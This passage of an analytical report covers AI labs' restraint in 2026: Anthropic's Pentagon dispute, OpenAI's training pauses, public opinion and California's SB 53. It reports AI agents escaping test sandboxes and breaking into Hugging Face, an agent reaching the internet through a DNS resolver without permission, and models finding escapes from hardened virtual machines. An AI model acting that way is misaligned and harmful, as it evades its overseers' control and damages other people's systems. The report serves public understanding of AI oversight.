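In the earlier model, a government that wants strongly enough to make an example of a lab will press it even when it expects a refusal. The record fits that case better than one in which the government wanted only the work. If so, a firmer or better-publicised promise would not have protected Anthropic, and might have made it a more useful example.

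### The rivals who signed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that the deal included a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a customer, which is a reason for some caution about his description.

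By the spring, Google and four other companies had also agreed to any lawful use of their technology. Google's agreement included an unenforceable statement of what the technology was intended for.

These companies gained from the dispute, but there is little evidence that they caused it. Hegseth was already talking about other willing vendors on 24 February, and a deal announced within hours of the break must have been under discussion beforehand. The rivals may just have been the next available suppliers. Business shifted to a rival more clearly outside defence, where one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Government pressure produced that gain, whether or not the rival had sought it.

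Their readiness almost certainly made it easier to punish Anthropic. Hegseth used it as an argument in the meeting, and he could hardly have promised "a better and more patriotic service" if nobody had been offering one. But the substitutes weren't perfect. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the model.

The government's response to Anthropic's next model was stronger evidence of the same point. After the company announced Mythos in April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use the model. Lin's injunction had by then suspended Trump's ban, so the agencies weren't necessarily defying it. Still, officials were willing to work with a supposed security risk when it had something they couldn't get elsewhere. A government can punish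 a lab more easily when many rivals could replace it, so staying ahead gives a lab some protection.

Judging by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, no rival lab filed a brief in its own name in the appeals case. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed a joint brief on its side. Apple's competitors supported Apple more openly against the FBI in 2016. The legal danger to competitors is similar in the two cases, but in 2026 several of Anthropic's rivals were selling the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused to sell.

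### What Anthropic lost, and whether its limits held

The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the agreement's maximum value.

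How much of this happened is unclear. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and some contractors began looking for replacements. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the surviving designation has cost it billions in lost business. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation, and argued that it hadn't yet lost its federal contracts, but the Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its own contracts. Lin gave the growth little weight because it came after her injunction. The injunction probably prevented most of the damage, since the broadest bans had been in effect for only 27 days.

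A buyer that leaves because it dislikes the terms is making an ordinary choice, as Anthropic itself said. But the government-wide ban and the order to contractors were targeted pressure. Whether the surviving designation was also targeted pressure depends on whether one believes the government's account of the risk.

Anthropic kept both limits, but they may not have prevented anything. It never had a way to check how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon denied wanting the forbidden uses. Anthropic has kept its own model out of such work as far as a contract can, and has perhaps drawn attention to the weak legal limits on surveillance. But if the department does want those uses later, it has other suppliers that accept any lawful use.

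### Similar limits that drew less pressure

Google and OpenAI both included safety language in their arrangements with the Pentagon, and the government didn't punish either, most likely because the Pentagon kept the final say. A clause about what a technology is "intended" for lets the customer decide what the company's stated principle means. Anthropic wanted a prohibition instead. A lab can therefore avoid pressure and keep its contract by weakening a limit until it no longer constrains anyone, but doing so gives up much of the safety aim.

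Whose plans a refusal obstructs seems to predict government pressure better than how much revenue the lab loses. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth, but Washington had no reason to object because the refusal suited its own policy. Officials similarly supported CVS when it stopped selling cigarettes.

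These comparisons can't isolate the cause. Anthropic differed from its competitors in more than its contract terms. It was more deeply involved in classified work, it campaigned for AI regulation, and Amodei believed the administration also disliked it for not supporting Trump. The country was also conducting military operations at the time. Another president, or a less combative defence secretary, might have let the contract end.

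This case shows that an American government will impose penalties far larger than the contract at stake, and that courts may take months to stop some of them and may uphold others, but a single case can't show how often this will happen. Because it concerns a refusal to a powerful customer, it also reveals little about promises to pause training. Anthropic was abandoning those promises that same week, though no official had asked it to. If the September ruling survives, the government will no longer need to prove bad intent when the next lab refuses, and that lab's managers will know this before they negotiate.

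## What rivals did when a lab actually held back

When a lab stops training or keeps a finished model to itself, its competitors usually have more to gain than any government does. Labs have held back often enough that outsiders can examine how competitors responded. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, and in 2026 it paused training twice and postponed a release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These cases are rough natural experiments, but nobody can observe what competitors would have done if the lab had not held back.

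### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any text for several plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained model), on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's 2018 charter had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but no promise required the delay.

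Others caught up well before November. In *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some research teams adopted staged releases of their own. But in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The same month, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a language model that it described as more than five times the size of GPT-2.

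None of them seems to have hurried because OpenAI was waiting. Researchers were building larger models anyway, and GPT-2 earned almost no revenue for a rival to take. The case shows that withholding a model quickly loses its effect once outsiders can afford to repeat the work. A leading model now costs far more to train, so withholding one should work for longer against two graduates, though not necessarily against another big lab.

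Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview also appears to have been voluntary, since the company had dropped its pause trigger two months earlier. The public waited roughly three months for a model of the same class.

OpenAI was the rival best placed to fill the gap. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work as a result (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By then both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but it also had its own reasons for caution. Officials had already held up GPT-5.6, and carelessly launching a model that can break into other people's systems is a serious risk for the company that makes it.

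### When did OpenAI's first pause begin?

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests escaped the isolated computers they were running on and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert went off on 19 July, investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

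Accounts differ on when the pause that followed took place. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, puts it in late July. News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* (2026) quotes Emmanuel Marill, the head of OpenAI's European business, as saying the company stopped training Astra for two weeks in August.

Both are probably right, because there were two measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company halted some of the work in its research clusters immediately after the incident. The halt covered any frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI restored a limited, safer way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

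OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI described this pause in the past tense on 18 August without giving a start date, so if Marill is right about the month, it must have begun in the first few days of August. OpenAI had begun holding back around 20 July, so the training pause most likely came about two weeks later. The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned was still on hold on 18 August.

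A prior promise partly explains this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the level it calls Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. The promise gave OpenAI a reason to slow Astra down, but it had already stopped the tool-using runs more than two weeks earlier because of the break-in. A lab with no safety framework would presumably have done the same after its own agents took administrator control of one of its research clusters.

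The slowdown kept Astra off the market only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards for release. Ten days later, GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

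### The second pause and a delayed model

On 20 September another agent accessed the internet without permission while working on an information-search task. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was minor compared with the July break-in, but OpenAI had been strengthening these same controls since then. Kahn quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that all use of the company's most capable models would stay stopped until it had hardened its systems further.

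OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. It was a few days shorter than the August pause but broader, covering both training and evaluation of the strongest models. By then Astra had a formal Critical rating, and the framework's requirement for safeguards during development applied in full. But OpenAI explained the pause by saying that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls, and that it would wait until it had closed the gap and attacked the system again itself.

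During the pause, OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its tendency to do things nobody had authorised. The company applied a standard to a finished product before anything had gone wrong with customers, so the delay was closer than either pause to what a safety framework is supposed to produce. The commercial wait was short. Outside testers had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

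OpenAI did benefit from holding back. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company moved this work into environments with no internet connection and set its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found some, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain the software they run).

### Did OpenAI lose ground?

The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It introduced a new version of the index in October, so earlier scores are a poor baseline. The later rankings can show whether OpenAI was still near the top, but not exactly how far it had fallen.

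| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What rivals did | Artificial Analysis ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July to 18 August | Halted tool-using research runs, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down | Older index |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra, paused from the 20th, postponed GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Older index |
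| October | Ended the pause on the 1st | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead | Google first |
| November | Had GPT-6.2 Astra tested | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th | Anthropic first and OpenAI second during the month |

The rankings come from three Artificial Analysis pages dated October and November 2026: *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

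OpenAI was still in the leading group in November, so it had either lost little or made up most of the loss within two months. Google and Anthropic each held first place in those months, but neither Gemini 4 Carbon nor Fable 5.2 can have begun as a response to the 11-day pause. A large model takes months to train and test, so both must have been well advanced before 20 September. A competitor might have brought its launch forward by a week or two, which outsiders would not notice because labs seldom announce launch dates far in advance.

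OpenAI says that holding back hurt it. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. This is believable because the two pauses add up to about 25 days, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. But some research continued throughout, so the loss was less than 25 days. Altman and Brockman were also arguing for limits that would bind their competitors, and saying the pause hurt OpenAI helps their case.

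The safeguards that came out of the pauses may slow a lab down more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, a lab that monitored all its work this way would have a sixth less for the work itself, which is like stopping for two months of every year. The true loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, but it recurs every year, and a rival that skips the monitoring benefits without having to react.

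### Why these pauses say little about long ones

Rivals had hardly any time to respond. OpenAI announced the August training pause after it was over, although it had said on 7 August that it was slowing Astra. It announced the September pause on the 25th, five days after the start date it later gave and six days before the end. It said publicly on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. A competitor relying on these announcements would have wrongly believed for three weeks that training was still paused. If no lab used that time to speed up, the reason could be that three or four weeks is too short to replan a training run, hire a team or win over a customer whose existing product still works.

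The pauses also followed break-ins, unlike the pause that Anthropic's old policy described. A lab that stops at a capability threshold gives up progress that its rivals would consider safe. Nobody would have considered it safe for OpenAI to carry on, so some of its lost time was due to the break-ins. Its rivals also had reason to worry about their own systems. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, several had disclosed that their models had misbehaved in similar ways. A lab that has just found the same weakness in its own sandboxes is less likely to speed up when a competitor pauses.

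A long pause would also test whether customers would renew with a company whose models were falling behind, whether researchers who wanted to work on the most capable systems would leave, and whether investors would move their money. Karnofsky's prediction that a lone pause would energise the labs just behind the leader is about a long pause, so OpenAI's experience isn't evidence for or against it.

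Brief pauses may become routine. OpenAI told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure that requires staff to pause a training run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If labs often pause for a day or a week, rivals will learn to ignore the pauses, and there will be less for anyone to exploit.

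### Nine hours on 12 September

Between the two pauses, the heads of the leading labs publicly supported slower development. OpenAI promised to build a voluntary effort with other labs "with or without government support", and Altman raised a joint pause at a staff meeting. Days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, with outside evaluators inside the labs and coordination between countries. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

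In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Of these announcements, only this one involved an obvious sacrifice, though a nervous stock market or unfinished accounts would also have been good reasons to wait.

The endorsements were also politically convenient. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The labs could have feared both their own models and Congress, and their statements that Saturday aren't enough to tell the two motives apart.

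Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every lab has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace on its own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, thought market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

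David Sacks, a former Trump official, promoted the argument that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. That night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to have the rules written in their favour) or an election stunt.

Sacks was reasonable to demand a costly signal, since a company that wants rules mainly to hamper its competitors wouldn't slow down before the rules applied to them. But a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may also believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and by his standard it would look like a fraud. He had also spent the day arguing that slowing down would be a mistake, so a lab that accepted his dare could expect little thanks.

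Oddly, the people most hostile to coordination recommended unilateral restraint. Zuckerberg and Huang wanted each company to set its own pace, and Sacks wanted two of them to hold back first. The labs that had tried holding back asked others to join them.

OpenAI did stop eight days later without a government order, but it stopped because an agent had escaped, not because of Sacks. Its postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's training delay in November are closer to what he asked for. Neither company slowed down for more than a few months, and by October Altman was still taking employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

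### Washington and Beijing

President Trump didn't join in. In the week OpenAI announced its second pause, he met Xi Jinping, China's president, and agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way.

The president was ruling out a slowdown by the government, and Condon's report of his remarks contains no threat against OpenAI for pausing. AI executives, including Brockman, were expected at the White House on 29 September, the day after OpenAI postponed its model. By contrast, the administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from government business within days of a refusal by the company. OpenAI's pause withheld nothing the Pentagon had asked for, and it ended before anyone in government had to go without a model. The president might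 react differently to a year-long pause, given how he talks about the lead over China.

The day after Amodei's essay, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". That left little time for China to respond, and less than two weeks later Xi agreed to exchange information about the dangers of AI in general. The agreement didn't commit Chinese labs to match a pause in San Francisco, but it also doesn't show that they sped up because of one. Amodei had assumed that Chinese developers would keep going, so he limited how far American labs should hold back to the size of the American lead.

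### Did anyone take advantage?

There is no good public evidence that a lab or a state openly used any of these pauses to recruit, sell or overtake. The nearest thing to a sales pitch was Anthropic's argument in August, citing a 186-page risk report, that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios then described OpenAI as the one to blink first, which a customer choosing between the two companies could easily have read as favoring Anthropic. But Anthropic made its argument days before OpenAI announced its training pause, so it can't have been exploiting the announcement. A month later Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down, which a company trying to profit from being faster would be unlikely to do.

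On recruitment, Siddiqui mentions resignations at OpenAI and public warnings from former researchers, but these came before the September pause. If rivals hired some of those people, OpenAI's restraint hadn't made them available.

Rivals may have stayed silent partly because of the circumstances. The public was alarmed and legislators were looking for a target, so a company that mocked OpenAI for being careful would have drawn unwelcome attention, and it might have had to announce an escape of its own soon afterwards. Press coverage would not show whether a rival quietly took advantage by telling its engineers to hurry or calling OpenAI's customers.

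Anthropic's November delay should be more informative than either of OpenAI's pauses. The company announced it in advance and no break-in forced it, so this time competitors know that a leading lab is holding back while they still have time to respond.

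## Customers, staff and public opinion: what restraint earned

A lab that gives up contracts for safety may gain customers who approve, employees who prefer to work there, or voters who make the lab awkward to punish. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is the best case for measuring these gains, because it happened in public on a known date. The gains would have to be large to offset the losses. Anthropic told the court it stood to lose billions of dollars, and insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) estimated that a lasting blacklisting would cost it tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

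### The weekend after the refusal

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives daily US estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, as news spread that OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling over the two days. Claude rose to first in Apple's US app store, from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

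These percentages make the movement of users sound larger than it was. Lee doesn't say how many people removed ChatGPT. Its daily US audience fell 13% that Saturday, but people probably use a work tool less at weekends anyway, and the audience was only 2% smaller than a week before. Even a small boycott could have mattered much more to Claude than to ChatGPT, though, because ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users. If only 1% of them had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

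ChatGPT was back in first place by 9 March. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) concluded that the news had driven Claude's surge, with no lasting change in what consumers wanted, and 9to5Mac (2026) called the backlash short-lived. But a store ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so it can't show whether Claude's new users stayed. Removals of ChatGPT also stayed high after it regained first place. According to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026), they were 413% above the previous year's level in March and still 132% above it in April, though some of that increase may reflect a larger number of users.

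### Whether the new customers stayed

Visits to Claude's website kept rising through the spring, from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, according to Similarweb, an analytics firm that estimates web traffic from a panel of users. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, adds that visits then levelled off at around 950 million a month from May to August. The share of new users still visiting six months later rose from 25% to 45%. So most of the growth lasted, but the panel data don't show how much of it came from the dispute.

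Claude's growth had many other causes. In early February, Anthropic had run a Super Bowl ad promoting Claude as an assistant without ads. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that record numbers of consumers began paying between January and February, a period that overlapped with both the ad and coverage of the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief by another app-tracking firm, found that Claude had been climbing since late January and attributed this mainly to better products and campaigns to get people to install it. The share of users abandoning Claude had already fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. ChatGPT had also been losing ground for months, mainly to Google's Gemini.

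The firm's figures for the following month fit that explanation less well. In the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading apps rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March, a change Apptopia's research head called "a step function". The biggest jump therefore came after the refusal, not after the advertisement. A new feature for importing saved memories from another chatbot may also have helped. Most likely, the dispute led many people to try Claude, and they stayed because they liked it.

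Estimates of Claude's consumer growth vary widely. The app-tracking firm AppMagic estimated that spending in Claude's mobile apps rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). For every dollar people spent in ChatGPT's apps, they spent 3 cents in Claude's in January and 31 cents in July. Yet card payments by 28 million US consumers show that the number of paying Claude customers grew only about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gap may partly exist because card statements usually list in-app purchases as payments to Apple or Google.

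If the dispute caused half the rise AppMagic measured, a generous assumption, it would have added about $45 million a month in consumer spending, or $540 million a year, before app store fees and the cost of running the models. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the extra spending could plausibly have offset its loss. Even then, it would not have covered the billions that Anthropic said it could lose through targeted pressure.

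### Business revenue, and customers who may have left

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, Particle News reports. Product quality and demand for coding tools explain this growth at least as well as the refusal does, and probably much better. SemiAnalysis (2026) attributes Anthropic's commercial lead to Claude Code, its programming tool. PitchBook (2026) puts business customers at 80% of revenue, so consumers, including those who had never heard of the dispute, account for at most about $9 billion. Some companies may have chosen Claude because Anthropic kept its word under pressure, but there seems to be no survey of their reasons.

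There is also no public count of customers who left because of the refusal. Some contractors looked for replacements, and one partner switched models to serve a federal agency, but those customers were reacting to the government's penalties. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings, so they are weak evidence of actual losses.

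Export controls might also drive foreign customers away. After the controls took two Anthropic models out of use in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that buyers abroad might drift towards home-grown models. That was a forecast, and a lab with no safety commitments could lose foreign customers the same way. American companies that complained about Claude that month objected to how much they were spending on it, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

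The revenue figures would not show a modest loss of customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent before, at approximately 900%. If those customers together spend nine times as much as before, a few hundred could leave over a refusal without noticeably changing the total.

### Letters, resignations and missing data on hiring

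Many employees of rival labs took Anthropic's side. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini. Dean was among the 30 or more employees of the two companies who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

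Resigning is a bigger personal sacrifice than signing a letter alongside hundreds of colleagues. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". One named resignation doesn't show that staff left in large numbers or that Anthropic gained a recruit.

Staff pressure also failed to stop Google from accepting looser terms that spring. A protest letter there collected around a thousand signatures, about a quarter as many as the one against Project Maven in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once organised through. Some staff didn't know about the new letter.

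These letters don't show whether restraint helps a lab hire and keep people. To find out, we would need figures from before and after the dispute on how many candidates accepted offers, how many employees left and where they went. No such figures appear to be public, so the main evidence is still Amodei's own account of what recruits tell him. Anthropic kept its limits and still lost a researcher in September, who quit warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The warning was about the whole industry, so it isn't good evidence that anyone left because Anthropic dropped its pause promise.

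### What the polls asked

In most polls taken during the dispute, respondents favoured letting companies set limits, by margins that depended on the question. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by a technology think tank, came out two days before Trump's ban. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March, as did a Data for Progress survey for a group that campaigns against surveillance, published in Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). All three polls were conducted online.

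| Poll | Sample | What it asked | For the company | For the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% | Not given |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Who should decide if a company objects to a military use? | 42% (23% wanted a compromise) | 17% |
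| Change Research, 8–12 March | The same voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |

The wording of the last question probably helped Anthropic. It described the company's rules as meant "to prevent misuse", and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence "without conditions". A survey by the research firm EMI (2026), which asked only whether people supported AI firms working with the government on national security, found 31% in favour, 32% opposed and the rest neutral. EMI gave no sample size, but it reported that support ranged from 22% to 42% depending on which supplier provided the online respondents.

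Larger majorities agreed with Anthropic about the uses themselves. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults for an advocacy group, 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force (Rocco, *New Poll*, 2026). But people can hold that view and still think elected officials should make the rule. Gallup found 48% of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% in favour, but *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports that views changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them.

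Party loyalty mattered most when people had to choose between named opponents. In February, 65% of Republicans told Morning Consult that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants otherwise. When asked to weigh company limits against full military access, 43% chose the limits. Two weeks later, 14% of Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Anthropic, while 62% sided with Hegseth. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and independents by 60% to 17%. The polls used different samples and questions, so they don't reliably measure a change in opinion. But between the two polls, Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", which may have influenced many Republicans.

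This limits how much protection public opinion can give a lab. Officials thinking of making an example of a company will worry most about a backlash among their own supporters, and Hegseth's supporters mostly agreed with him. In late February, 56% of adults had also heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. The polls didn't measure whether it would change anyone's vote. People who backed company limits didn't necessarily like the companies, since only 14% of adults trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military.

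### Keeping a promise and retreating from one

Anthropic's two limits had been in its military contracts for about two years without a visible rush of customers. The rush came when Anthropic kept the limits under threat, as the theory of costly signals would predict. But people may have responded mostly to the publicity, much of which came from the punishment. A lab that quietly kept an equally expensive promise might have gained nothing.

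Consumers didn't seem to mind that Anthropic broke a different promise in the same week by dropping its commitment to pause. Claude reached the top of the app store four days later. Most new users had probably never heard of the commitment, and the specialists who felt misled are too few to show up in download figures. So a lab can gain customers while losing the trust of people who follow its policies closely.

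OpenAI's case comes closest to testing whether retreating from a commitment harms a lab more than never making one. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, then signed its own deal within hours of the break. Customers organised a boycott. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan's account mentions no such reaction to Elon Musk's xAI, which had also signed. That suggests people punish apparent hypocrisy more than open willingness to sign, but xAI had far fewer customers to lose, and OpenAI had signed while the dispute was still front-page news. Google's deal drew much less attention than OpenAI's, even though Google had abandoned a published pledge in 2025.

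The backlash may have helped Anthropic's safety aim as well as its sales. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some real guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's contained none. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so other clauses could undermine that guarantee. But if the guarantee holds, OpenAI, under pressure from its customers and staff, ended up with firmer limits than Google, which signed later and more quietly.

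Investors may value restraint less than consumers do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be odd if Anthropic thought this willingness attracted shareholders.

Anthropic hasn't given up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so nobody has yet seen how the customers they attracted would react if it did. Most could cancel within a month. The risk of losing them gives the company another reason to hold firm, much as the bet does for Schelling's house buyer, but the amount at stake is small compared with what the government can take away.

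## When the law holds a lab to its own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own safety framework, and the state can take violators to court. A lab that makes voluntary promises can therefore face fines it would have avoided by promising less.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover capability thresholds and safeguards,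 both of which the company chooses itself, as well as outside assessment and the security of unreleased models.

A lab can change its safety framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully delete a test from the framework and then release a model without running it, but it breaks the law if it skips a test that the framework still includes. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

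Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company this large. Late amendments reduced the limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a rival can complain about a broken promise but can't bring the case itself. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

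SB 53 does little to help a lab resist a government customer by saying that the law leaves it no choice. The statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

### The Midas Project's accusation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place and alleged that it had broken SB 53.

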